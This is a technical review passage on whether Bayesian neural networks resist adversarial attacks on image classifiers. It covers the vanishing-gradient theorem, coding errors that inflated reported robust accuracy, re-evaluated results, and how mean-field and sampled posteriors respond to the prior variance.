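*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) showed that this erratic behaviour harms accuracy. The simplest example is the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black in every image. The weights attached to those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, each sampled network multiplies the noise by weights drawn from the prior and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay instead shrinks these weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corners.

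BNNs sampled by HMC consequently did worse than a single ordinary network on many kinds of corrupted image. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 pictures, a ResNet-20 sampled by HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network, even though it was more than 5 points better on clean pictures. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the problem to any linear dependency among the inputs, including pixels that are always black. The argument that the average gradient vanishes assumes that the data lie in a subspace, so it relies on the same condition that makes noise off the subspace most damaging.

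Real images lie only approximately in a linear subspace. If they lie on a curved manifold, reflecting an input across it changes the posterior, so neither the symmetry argument nor Bortolussi and colleagues' proof applies. The symmetry argument also doesn't cover changes along the subspace. If the network has not fitted the data perfectly, an attacker can follow any gradient that remains in those directions.

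### Adversarial examples near a zero gradient

Even an exactly zero gradient at x leaves open what happens a short distance away. Suppose that a BNN averages two networks on a two-class problem, and that t measures distance from the data manifold. In the first network, the logit of the correct class minus that of the other class is 3 + 10t, and in the second it is 3 − 10t. The networks agree at t = 0 and have opposite slopes. The probability of the correct class is:

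| t | First network | Second network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The slope of the average is zero at t = 0, yet the average falls from 0.95 to 0.50 by t = 1. It falls equally fast in the other direction, because the clean image lies at a peak of the BNN's confidence. An attack that starts at the peak has no gradient to follow, but PGD can start from a random point within the attack radius. At t = 0.1 the slope is −0.44, so an attack starting there would reduce the BNN's confidence.

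In this example, the attack destroys the BNN's confidence but does not change the predicted label. The two logit differences always add up to 6, and the average probability stays above one half whenever their sum is positive. With two classes, exact cancellation around a positive value therefore protects the label at any distance, even from an attacker who does not use gradients.

This protection can fail with three classes. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 3 in both networks, and the two wrong classes have logits of 10t and −10t in the first network and −10t and 10t in the second. All the slopes again cancel at t = 0, where the correct class has an average probability of 0.91. At t = 0.5, the first network gives one wrong class a probability of 0.88, and the second gives the other wrong class the same probability. The average is then 0.12 for the correct class and 0.44 for each wrong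 class, so the BNN gives a wrong answer. The correct class stops being the most probable at about t = 0.37.

Whether an attack succeeds off the manifold depends on how the logits of the different classes vary there. If every class's logit varied independently and by the same amount, the class with the highest mean logit would always have the highest average probability. A BNN would then be robust to any attack within a radius where its mean logits stayed in the same order. The theorem guarantees neither condition, because it concerns the slope at points on the manifold, and an attack of any positive radius can leave the manifold.

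### Tests of the vanishing gradient

Carbone and colleagues first checked whether the gradients shrink outside the idealised limit. They trained BNNs on the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, with 32 to 512 units per hidden layer and 5,000 to 15,000 training points. The average gradient got smaller as the networks and the training set grew. This is weak evidence for cancellation. If the crescents have any thickness, the data fill a patch of the plane, and no direction within that patch leads off the manifold. A network that fits such data well has a small gradient even without averaging.

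Carbone and colleagues also measured gradients on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST. Single networks had gradients far from zero, but the average gradient shrank as they added posterior samples, and was close to zero with about 100. It shrank faster for HMC than for variational inference. Averaging over almost any set of differing networks would shrink the gradient somewhat. The average of M independent gradients that point in random directions is typically 1/√M times as long as a single one, so it would be ten times shorter with 100 samples. An attack such as FGSM uses only the sign of each component, so a very small gradient can still direct it. Carbone and colleagues noted this too, and attacked the networks to test whether the small gradients were still useful to an attacker.

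### Accuracy under attack, as first published

They attacked 500 images at an L∞ radius of 0.1, computing the gradient from 250 posterior samples. PGD took 15 steps. For comparison, a random attack moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 with equal chance. These are the accuracies they reported, in per cent:

| Dataset and posterior | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
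| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Feng and colleagues accept the theory of vanishing gradients, but these accuracy figures did not survive their re-evaluation, which found errors in the code.

In three of the table's four rows, random noise lowered accuracy more than either attack did, which Carbone and colleagues took as evidence that the gradient had vanished. But the noise stays within the same radius as the attacks, so if the BNN misclassifies an image after noise but not after an attack, the attack missed an adversarial example. The true robust accuracy of the HMC network on MNIST could therefore be at most 85%, not 96% or 97%.

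The theorem also doesn't explain why random noise did more harm than FGSM. If the signs of the gradient were meaningless, FGSM should do about as much damage as noise. On MNIST with HMC, FGSM left 11 percentage points more of the images correctly classified than noise did, a gap of about six standard errors with 500 images. This may be because many gradients were exactly zero after rounding. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM would leave those pixels unchanged. On FashionMNIST with variational inference, PGD did much less harm than FGSM, though it should be at least as strong, which again suggests that the search was failing.

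Part of the damage from noise fits the mechanism that Izmailov and colleagues described. Random noise spreads over all 784 input directions. MNIST images hardly vary in most of them, and an HMC posterior keeps large random weights in those low-variance directions.

### The survey of over 1,000 networks

Ordinary networks often become easier to attack as they become more accurate. If the theorem applies to real BNNs, they should instead become harder to attack, because better-fitted and wider networks are closer to the limit in which the gradient vanishes. Carbone and colleagues tested this on more than 1,000 BNN architectures, trained with HMC or variational inference on the same two datasets, and compared them with ordinary networks. They attacked each network with FGSM and measured the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the test images.

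Accuracy and robustness rose together for the BNNs sampled by HMC, and wider networks were more robust. For variational inference, robustness seemed to fall as accuracy rose, as it did for ordinary networks, and greater width helped only sometimes and only on MNIST. This difference fits the theory, since the theorem assumes the exact posterior, which HMC approximates more closely. However, the survey used a different attack strength for each training method, so it cannot show which method was the most robust overall. Gradient masking would also produce a positive correlation for HMC, because a more accurate network often gives the correct class a probability closer to one, where the gradient can round to zero.

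### The later experiments

The current version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper reports new attacks on networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using 50 posterior samples. The L∞ radius was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. The last column is an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which also follows gradients. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Dataset and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
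|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary network | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary network | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

PGD is now stronger than FGSM in every row, as it should be. On MNIST, the reported accuracy of variational inference under PGD fell from 93.8% to 50.8% at the same radius. The HMC networks still look much more robust than the ordinary ones, but their clean accuracy is 7 points lower on MNIST and 6 points lower on FashionMNIST. The attacks again used the average of the separate gradients, which should vanish according to the theorem, so they are a poor test of whether an attacker with a better objective would also fail.

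Bortolussi and colleagues also report that BNNs resisted a gradient-free attack better than ordinary networks did, which is relevant because the theorem offers no protection against such attacks. However, they limit the claim to specific gradient-free attacks, and any attack that estimates slopes from small trial changes to the input would also fail wherever the probability rounds to one.

An earlier version of the paper compared a BNN fitted by variational inference with a deep ensemble of 100 ordinary networks on 1,000 MNIST images. PGD reduced accuracy to 1.45% for a single ordinary network and 0.3% for the ensemble, but only to 89.8% for the BNN. Bortolussi and colleagues inferred that averaging networks trained from different random starts is not enough for robustness.

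The ensemble's result is also hard to reconcile with the theory. When the data lie in a linear subspace, training without weight decay leaves the weight components perpendicular to it at their starting values. The symmetry argument therefore applies to the ensemble too if those values are zero-mean Gaussian with equal variances. The ensemble's average gradient perpendicular to the subspace should then be close to zero, yet PGD attacks on it almost always succeeded. Either the attack used directions that the symmetry does not cover, or the cancellation of gradients perpendicular to the subspace gives little protection. Either way, something else must explain the BNN's high reported accuracy.

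None of these experiments compared different prior variances. The two papers list the widths, activation functions, step sizes and numbers of samples tested, but the lists do not include the prior variance. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that a wide prior makes a BNN harder to attack than a narrow one.

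## The re-evaluation of reported robust accuracy

Carbone and colleagues reported that a BNN sampled with HMC still classified 97.0% of MNIST images correctly under PGD. Feng and colleagues corrected the attack code, ran it again and got 2.2%. They were checking every paper they knew of that claimed robustness for BNNs, had public code and had not yet been rebutted. These were Smith and Gal's work on detection, the two papers on vanishing gradients by Carbone and colleagues and by Bortolussi and colleagues, and one on a training penalty that limits a BNN's slope. Feng and colleagues found errors in the code for each paper, and the reported robustness disappeared once they fixed them.

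### Three faults in the attack code

The networks produced very large logits, which made many gradients round to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit equals the probability of that class. If the correct class's logit is 150 above the others, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. Single-precision arithmetic, which most deep learning software uses, stores anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ as zero, so the computed gradient is exactly zero.

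Feng and colleagues solved this by dividing the logits by 100 while they computed the attack. A gap of 150 becomes 1.5, each of nine wrong classes gets a probability of about 7%, and the gradient is usable again. They then tested the attacked images with the logits unscaled, because rescaling can change a BNN's prediction where its networks disagree.

The code also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. This weights all networks equally instead of weighting network i by pᵢ/Σpⱼ, where pᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct class. As a result, networks that are already wrong have the most influence on the attack.

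Finally, the code applied the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself, but a BNN outputs probabilities because it has to average them. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and the remaining zeros into 0.085. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the true cross-entropy has a minimum of zero and no upper limit. Feng and colleagues found this fault in all the code they examined and write that it weakens the attack.

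But the extra softmax alone should weaken FGSM and PGD only slightly, because it mainly reduces the gradient's magnitude and both attacks normally use only the gradient's signs. It may even have offset the wrong weighting. After a second softmax, a network's loss is roughly a constant minus pᵢ, so the average of the separate gradients for M sampled networks is roughly −(1/M) Σ ∇ₓpᵢ, which points in the same direction as the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The rounding to zero therefore probably caused most of the inflated accuracy, but Feng and colleagues corrected the faults together and did not report their separate effects.

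### The corrected figures and their radius

These are the accuracies on MNIST, in per cent:

| Posterior | No attack, re-run | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-run | PGD, reported | PGD, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9 | 96.0 | 11.6 | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference | 97.4 | 93.6 | 51.5 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The HMC network's reported accuracy under PGD was slightly higher than the accuracy the re-run measured without an attack. With 500 test images, the difference could be due to chance, so the original attack probably left most images effectively unchanged.

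Carbone and colleagues stated a radius of 0.1 for their reported accuracy, while an appendix by Feng and colleagues gives 0.3, the customary radius for MNIST, for the re-run. The FGSM code that Feng and colleagues reprint uses 0.3 unless the user sets another value, which may explain the difference. The re-run also used 40 steps of PGD instead of 15. The fall from 97.0% to 2.2% therefore combines the effects of correcting the attack, running it for more steps and tripling the radius, and it does not show how robust these networks are at 0.1.

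Other results suggest that the errors matter at the smaller radius too. On FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.1, Carbone and colleagues reported robust accuracies of 82.6% for HMC and 91.6% for variational inference. Feng and colleagues' own BNNs, which had a different architecture, scored 6.7% and 5.5%. They also found the extra softmax and the averaged gradients in the code of a later paper on certified training. These errors had produced a robust accuracy of 40% for HMC on FashionMNIST at 0.1, where Feng and colleagues would expect about 6%.

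Only the case of HMC on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 remains open. Bortolussi and colleagues' later figure of 86.4% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because their attack still used the wrong weighting.

### BNNs compared with ordinary networks

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and attacked the loss of the averaged prediction. On clean images the BNNs were about as accurate as ordinary networks with the same architecture, so differences in clean accuracy do not distort the comparison. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, for a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST and for a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10:

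| Training | MNIST (0.3), FGSM | MNIST (0.3), PGD | FashionMNIST (0.1), FGSM | FashionMNIST (0.1), PGD | CIFAR-10 (8/255), FGSM | CIFAR-10 (8/255), PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.57 | 32.8 | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 | 0.52 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| MFVI | 2.6 | 0.64 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.9 | 0.60 | 23.9 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
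| Ordinary network | 37.2 | 1.10 | 34.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

Under PGD, every network did worse than random guessing. The ordinary network had the highest accuracy on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, although the differences were too small to matter in practice. On CIFAR-10, all three BNNs were more accurate than the ordinary network under FGSM, a one-step attack, by as much as 20 points, but the advantage vanished under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have wrongly suggested that the BNNs were more robust.

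Every accuracy at these radii is so close to zero that a moderate difference could go undetected. At smaller radii, Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for BNNs either, but their results varied so widely that a modest one remains possible. They credit the first negative result to Arno Blaas, who had earlier studied the prior variance with Roberts. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

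The HMC results may be weaker evidence about the exact posterior than the method's reputation suggests. According to their appendix, Feng and colleagues discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, and each sample used 20 steps of size 0.001. With random momentum of the usual size, a weight that the data do not constrain moves by about 0.02 per sample, in a random direction each time, so it drifts by about 0.28 over 200 samples. If the prior variance was 1, such a weight should vary with a standard deviation of 1. The cancellation of gradients depends on these unconstrained weights, so such a short run is a poor test of it. The appendix also gives a clean accuracy of about 96% for this configuration, while the table of results gives 99.3%, so the published figures may have come from different settings.

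Feng and colleagues accept the theorem about vanishing gradients but doubt that it explains the robustness reported in experiments. Bortolussi and colleagues had observed the cancellation in a setting simple enough to check. They placed the training inputs on a straight line in the plane and measured the slope of each model's prediction perpendicular to that line. With 512 hidden units, the average slope was 0.013 for the HMC network whose likelihood assumed the most noise, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network. The sampled networks still had different slopes, as the theorem allows.

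### Earlier signs of masked gradients

The rounding problem had come up four years before the re-evaluation. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) used networks based on the work of Carbone and colleagues, fitted by MFVI with a prior variance of 1. These networks were often so confident that the probability of the correct class effectively reached one and no gradient remained. Däubener and colleagues therefore attacked the gap between the logits of the correct class and the strongest wrong class, which does not level off as the network becomes more confident.

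They also proposed a faster attack that avoids sampling. The attacker builds one ordinary network from the posterior means of the weights, computes adversarial examples for it, and uses them against the BNN. On MNIST, FGSM on this network was about as strong as FGSM with gradients from five posterior samples, and took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. On FashionMNIST, it matched FGSM with seven samples. PGD on the mean network worked less well because its many steps overfitted the attack to that one network.

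Däubener and colleagues concluded that BNNs inherently mask gradients because they are random. This is a warning for the defender, because attackers can get around the masking by sampling more often or by using the posterior means. Using the means suits MFVI because its posterior has a single peak centred on them. But HMC samples may come from several peaks, and averaging weights from different peaks may not give a working network.

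A second sign came from within the original group. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried attacks that do not use the BNN's own gradient. Wicker and Laurenti were also among the authors of the 2020 theorem. They compared three methods with PGD:

- Finite differences estimate the gradient by making small trial changes to the image and observing how the BNN's averaged prediction responds.
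- A surrogate attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions and then follows that network's gradient.
- A genetic algorithm starts with random changes within the attack radius and scores them by the BNN's loss. It keeps the better of randomly chosen pairs, combines the winners, alters some of them at random, and repeats the process.

On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the HMC networks remained about 95% accurate under PGD. The genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which the gradient attacks had failed. The surrogate attack also did considerably better than PGD, while finite differences did about as well as PGD. On FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.05, the genetic algorithm again beat PGD on HMC networks, by up to 30%. PGD was the strongest attack on the other approximations.

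Random search should not normally beat a gradient-based attack, so when it does, the gradient is probably masked. Yuan and colleagues attributed the result to the vanishing gradients described in the theorem, but rounding would produce the same pattern. It defeats finite differences as well as gradient attacks, but not attacks computed on a surrogate network, which has its own gradients. Part of the gap may also be due to a weak baseline, since their PGD took only five steps.

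They noted that the HMC networks remained considerably more robust than ordinary networks are usually reported to be. However, a genetic algorithm has to search 784 pixels without guidance, so its success rate also gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

Two other papers from 2021 reported benefits for larger networks. According to Feng and colleagues, Adaku Uchendu and colleagues claimed marginal improvements for two image architectures, VGG and DenseNet, trained by variational inference, and Yutian Pang and colleagues claimed surprising robustness for Bayesian versions of VGG. Neither group released code, so Feng and colleagues could not check for the same faults. Their own variational networks failed under PGD. This makes a large benefit from variational inference unlikely, but it does not show that either paper contains an error.

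### A checklist for later claims

Feng and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the errors they had found:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the separate losses.
2. Make sure that the attack does not apply the softmax a second time.
3. Fix the normalisation layers during testing, but leave dropout and other random components switched on.
4. Monitor the gradients throughout the attack. They should never vanish when the target is accuracy.
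5. Increase the radius to see whether the model breaks, and if it does, look for masked gradients. If it does not, attack an ordinary network with weights from the posterior, or several fixed samples.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack, a standard collection for testing defences.
7. Adapt the attack to everything the system does, including its use of uncertainty.

Some later work has adopted the stronger tests. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* attacks its variational BNNs with 50-step PGD and with PGD+, Feng and colleagues' attack on both accuracy and uncertainty. Other work still uses weaker settings. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares a BNN with an ordinary convolutional network and an ensemble, using FGSM on MNIST at radii of up to 0.05, a sixth of the usual radius. Its PGD attack takes ten steps of 1/255, so it can move a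 pixel at most 0.039 from its starting value. A network that withstands both attacks might still fail at the usual radius.

The idea that randomness protects a network also continues outside the Bayesian literature. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the values that one layer passes to the next. They measured how attacked images changed that layer's output and gave the noise the same pattern of correlations as those changes. They then retrained the later layers on clean images with the noise switched on. The weights are not random, so this is not a BNN, but an attacker faces a similar problem because the gradient changes with every draw of the noise.

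On FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.16, a self-adjusting version of PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for the network without noise, 4% with unstructured noise, and 33% with correlated noise. The claim satisfies part of the checklist. Preble and colleagues tested radii of up to 0.2, and accuracy fell as the radius grew. They also included Square, an attack that uses no gradients, which left 75% of images correctly classified at 0.16. The gradient attack was stronger, so the results do not show the pattern that revealed the masked gradients of HMC networks.

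It is less clear whether the evaluation followed the first recommendation. Preble and colleagues generated their attacks with a standard software library but do not describe averaging the prediction over several draws of the noise at each step. If each step used only one draw, the attack followed a noisy gradient, and a correctly averaged attack could lower the 33%. An attack computed with the noise switched off would be another useful test, similar to the fifth recommendation.

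The defence also relied on information about the attack, since by default its noise was derived from the same type and strength of attack used for testing. The protection carried over to other attacks, and noise patterns derived from images with random noise gave similar protection. But it came from retraining with carefully shaped noise, not from randomness alone, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images. Training directly on adversarial examples worked better, giving 74% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.1, compared with 57% for the correlated noise.

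## Mean-field posteriors compared with sampled ones

The advice to choose a small prior variance rests on proofs about MFVI, while the advice to choose a large one rests on a theorem about the exact posterior. Feng and colleagues found that strong attacks defeat both kinds of network. But the prior variance α² affects the two posteriors differently, so a finding about it under MFVI may not hold for a sampled BNN, or vice versa.

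### Weights that depend on one another

A network with one weight in each of two layers computes f(x) = w₂w₁x, and its slope is the product w₁w₂. If the training data fix this product at 1, the posterior might be split equally between the settings (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5). The expected product is then 1, but each weight has a mean of 1.25, so the product of the means is 1.56. Blaas and Roberts's layer-by-layer bound uses the product of the means. It overstates the slope because it doesn't account for one weight being small whenever the other is large.

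The error can also go the other way. If the two settings were (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 2), the means would still be 1.25 and the bound 1.56, but the average slope would be 2.13, so the bound would be false. A valid bound for a sampled posterior multiplies the layer norms within each sample and then averages the products, which is easy to do with HMC samples.

The prior variance determines how far the exact posterior spreads along such a trade-off. The settings (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) give the same function, but their squared weights sum to 2 and 4.25. With a prior variance of 0.1, the second setting has about 1/77,000 of the density of the first. The ratio is 0.32 with a variance of 1 and 0.89 with a variance of 10. Widening the prior can therefore raise the average norm of each layer, and so the layer-by-layer figure, without making any network in the posterior steeper.

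Independent Gaussians cannot follow the trade-off, so MFVI has to make both weights narrow. This weakens the influence of the prior variance, as a small regression shows. Suppose two inputs are equal in all 99 observations, each input is 1 or −1, and the noise variance is 1. The data pin down the sum of the two weights but leave their difference free. In the exact posterior, the difference keeps its prior variance of 2α². MFVI gives each weight a variance of 1/(1/α² + 99), which makes the difference as narrow as the sum:

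| Prior variance α² | Variance of w₁ − w₂, exact posterior | Variance of w₁ − w₂, MFVI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.020 |

An attacker who raises one input and lowers the other by the same amount changes the output in proportion to w₁ − w₂. As the prior widens, the effect of this change varies more and more across models in the exact posterior, but its spread barely grows in the MFVI posterior. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so something similar probably happens in the first layer of an image classifier. If so, experiments with MFVI understate how much the prior variance matters in a well-sampled BNN, at least for attacks that leave the data manifold.

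Pixels that are black in every training image are an exception, because MFVI leaves their weights at the prior just as exact inference does.

### When the KL term outweighs the data

The KL term is a sum over the individual weights. Moving a weight's mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the sum, in the units of the log-likelihood. Narrowing its standard deviation to half the prior's adds 0.32, and narrowing it to a tenth adds 1.81. At the optimum, the total KL cannot exceed the improvement in expected log-likelihood over the prior.

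With 5,000 training images and a prior whose networks give almost uniform predictions, the expected log-likelihood can improve by at most about 11,500. Blaas and Roberts' network has 29,642 weights and biases, so the KL divergence from the prior can average at most 0.39 for each. That is enough to narrow every weight's standard deviation from α to 0.46α, but only if no mean moves. A wider network has more weights but the same maximum improvement, so the average divergence allowed per weight is smaller.

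Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that in some networks the KL term eventually wins completely. As the width goes to infinity, the predictions of the best possible MFVI posterior converge to those of the prior. The theorem has these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, with any fixed number of layers, and the dataset is fixed.
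- The activation function φ is Lipschitz and odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z). Tanh and linear units qualify, and an extension covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant.
- The likelihood is Gaussian with the same noise variance everywhere, so the task is regression.
- Every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, and each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of inputs.

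The simplest version also omits the output bias. For some other likelihoods, including the two-class logistic likelihood, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance of the network's output converge to their prior values.

A network with one input and M linear hidden units shows why width is so expensive. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ vⱼuⱼx

where uⱼ and vⱼ are the weights into and out of unit j. Under the prior, the average slope is zero. To raise it to 1 with independent weights, MFVI has to move the means. The cheapest way costs √M, which is 10 for a width of 100 and 1,000 for a width of a million. A distribution that allows correlations can leave every mean at zero and give each pair uⱼ, vⱼ a correlation of 1/√M. The average slope is again 1, but the total cost is only about 0.5 at any width. The loss of correlations is therefore also what makes the data too expensive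 to fit.

Coker and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on two observations, with target values of −1 and 1. Above a width of about 1,000, the mean prediction stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior's mean, which is zero. On two real datasets and several synthetic ones, tanh networks predicted worse as they became wider.

Their guarantees are much weaker than these results. For a network with L hidden layers and N training examples, the proof requires N^(L+1) to be small relative to the width. With three hidden layers and 5,000 examples, N^(L+1) is about 6 × 10¹⁴. The theorem describes how networks behave as their width becomes very large, but it gives no usable threshold for networks of practical size.

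A related problem, called over-pruning, appears at ordinary widths. MFVI can set a hidden unit's outgoing weights close to zero and let its incoming weights return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL penalty. In Blaas and Roberts' network, narrowing the 64 outgoing weights of a first-layer unit to a tenth of the prior's standard deviation adds about 116 nats to the penalty. Pruning the unit still lowers the total penalty if its 784 incoming weights contributed more than 0.15 nats each on average, and it improves the objective if this reduction outweighs any loss of fit. A pruned unit passes on little of the image or of an attacker's change to it.

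### ReLU and the constant predictor

The theorem does not extend to ReLU. For practically any activation function that is not odd, Coker and colleagues can construct a dataset on which the best MFVI posterior does not converge to the prior as the network gets wider. A ReLU unit's average output is positive under the prior and changes with the input. MFVI can use this by moving the mean of each output weight by 1/√M, which adds a total of 0.5 to the KL divergence from the prior.

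This fit is of little use for recognising digits. A Gaussian prior with equal variances treats all directions in the input space alike, so a unit's average output depends only on the L2 norm of the image. That average can help separate bright images from dark ones, but not a 3 from an 8 with the same norm. Coker and colleagues' ReLU results were mixed. On the two-observation dataset, a network about four million units wide stayed close to the prior. On other data there was sometimes little sign of convergence to the prior, although wider networks still tended to fit worse.

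Blaas and Roberts' BNN gave the same prediction for every image when α² was 0.01. The theorem cannot explain this, because their network used ReLU, had layers of only 32 to 64 units, and classified images into ten classes. They also shrank the prior at a fixed width, whereas Coker and colleagues increased the width with a prior scaled to keep the outputs at a stable size. The KL term may still be responsible, but neither paper shows whether it is.

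The prior's predictions may help explain why the failure occurred at a prior variance α² of 0.01 and not at 0.1. When α² is 0.01, the logits of a network drawn from the prior have a standard deviation of about 0.14 for a typical MNIST digit, and the expected loss is 2.31 per image, barely more than the 2.30 for a uniform guess. When α² is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 8, most random networks assign high probability to a wrong digit, and the expected loss is roughly 12. Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially by moving away from the prior at 0.1, but the first step away gains almost nothing at 0.01.

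A better solution may have existed even with a prior variance of 0.01. At that variance, giving a weight a mean of 0.5 adds 12.5 to the KL term, so the maximum improvement of 11,500 would offset about 920 such weights. Nobody has checked whether that many would be enough to classify the digits. Near the prior, the output weights average zero, so the gradient gives the earlier layers almost no information about the classes, while the KL term pulls the means of their weights back towards zero. Training could therefore have stalled near the prior even if a higher ELBO was available elsewhere.

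Starting MFVI from the means of a trained network would help separate the two explanations. If it returned to the constant prediction, the KL term would be the likely cause. Running HMC with the same prior would show whether the exact posterior also gives the same prediction for every image at this variance, or only its mean-field approximation does.

### One region of weight space or several

MFVI covers one region of weight space, whereas HMC may sample from several. Much of what MFVI leaves out doesn't affect the predictions, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Each setting of the weights in Blaas and Roberts' network has about 10¹⁶⁰ such equivalent copies, and a posterior that covers one copy makes the same predictions as one that covers them all. Covering more regions can change how a BNN responds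 to an attack only if the networks in those regions compute different functions.

Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal defended the mean-field approximation, which treats weights as independent, in *Liberty or Depth* (2020). They argued that a deep network can produce complex functions without a complicated distribution over its weights, because depth can make up for the missing correlations. For example, if u, v and w are independent weights in a linear network, and two paths through it have strengths uw and vw, those strengths are correlated because they share w.

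Earlier theory supports part of this argument. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, an MFVI network cannot be very uncertain between two regions where it is confident. This matters for detecting attacks, because an attacked image may lie between two groups of training images, where the network could be wrongly confident. With two hidden layers and enough width, however, some mean-field distribution can match any mean and variance of the output.

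Coker and colleagues reply that MFVI may not select a good mean-field distribution even when one exists. MFVI maximizes the ELBO, and under the conditions of their theorem the distribution that does so approaches the prior, even in a deep network. The two results are compatible because, although depth increases what independent weights can represent, the KL term can still give the better distribution a lower ELBO than one near the prior.

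### Giving the KL term less weight

A common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a number T below 1:

E[log p(D | θ)] − T · KL(q ‖ p(θ))

Coker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rescaling the KL term improved prediction, and suggest that rescaling may work by undoing excessive regularisation. In the example with linear units, multiplying the KL term by T makes the penalty for a slope of 1 equal to T√M, so a T of 0.1 would cancel the effect of making the network a hundred times wider.

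The change also alters the meaning of α². The penalty on a weight's mean becomes Tm²/(2α²), the same as with a prior variance of α²/T. A BNN with a prior variance of 0.1 and a T of 0.1 therefore penalises its means as much as an unmodified BNN with a prior variance of 1. Weights that the data do not constrain keep a variance of α², because only the KL term affects them. The other weights get narrower posteriors, as if each training example counted 1/T times.

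Florian Wenzel and colleagues studied a similar change to the exact posterior, called a cold posterior. They raised the whole posterior density to the power 1/T and found that a T below 1 improved predictions on ordinary test data. This sharpens the prior along with the likelihood, so its effect on the weights is different. With a prior variance of 1 and a T of 0.1, the three versions compare as follows:

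| | Prior variance with the same penalty on the means | Variance of a weight that the data do not constrain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified posterior | 1 | 1 |
| MFVI with the KL term multiplied by T | 10 | 1 |
| Cold posterior | 1 | 0.1 |

A cold posterior leaves the prior's influence on the means unchanged relative to the data term, so it peaks in the same place as the unmodified posterior. But it shrinks the random weights in directions where the training images do not vary. Those weights make a sampled BNN erratic on corrupted images, so a cold posterior might be less sensitive to such changes. It would also contain less of the variety that the argument for a wide prior depends on. As T approaches zero, all the probability gathers at the best-fitting weights, and the BNN behaves like an ordinary network. An experiment on prior variance and robustness therefore has to report T as well as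 α².

### Robustness under HMC

In his thesis *On the adversarial robustness of Bayesian machine learning models* (2021), Blaas found that an HMC network was no more robust than an ordinary one, which is evidence against a general benefit from accurate inference. But Feng and colleagues report this result in a single sentence, without the accuracies or the prior variance α², so we can't tell from their account whether a different α² would have made the HMC network more robust.

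Feng and colleagues suggest that better inference may still help a BNN's uncertainty withstand attack, and HMC's higher scores support this. They also say that function-space variational inference did better than MFVI and Monte Carlo dropout in the larger ResNet-18 network, but the CIFAR-10 figures for that network offer little support. Under PGD+, the three methods' average selective accuracies were within half a point of one another, less than the 1.5-point error reported for MFVI. Under ordinary PGD, dropout scored highest, at 22.9%.

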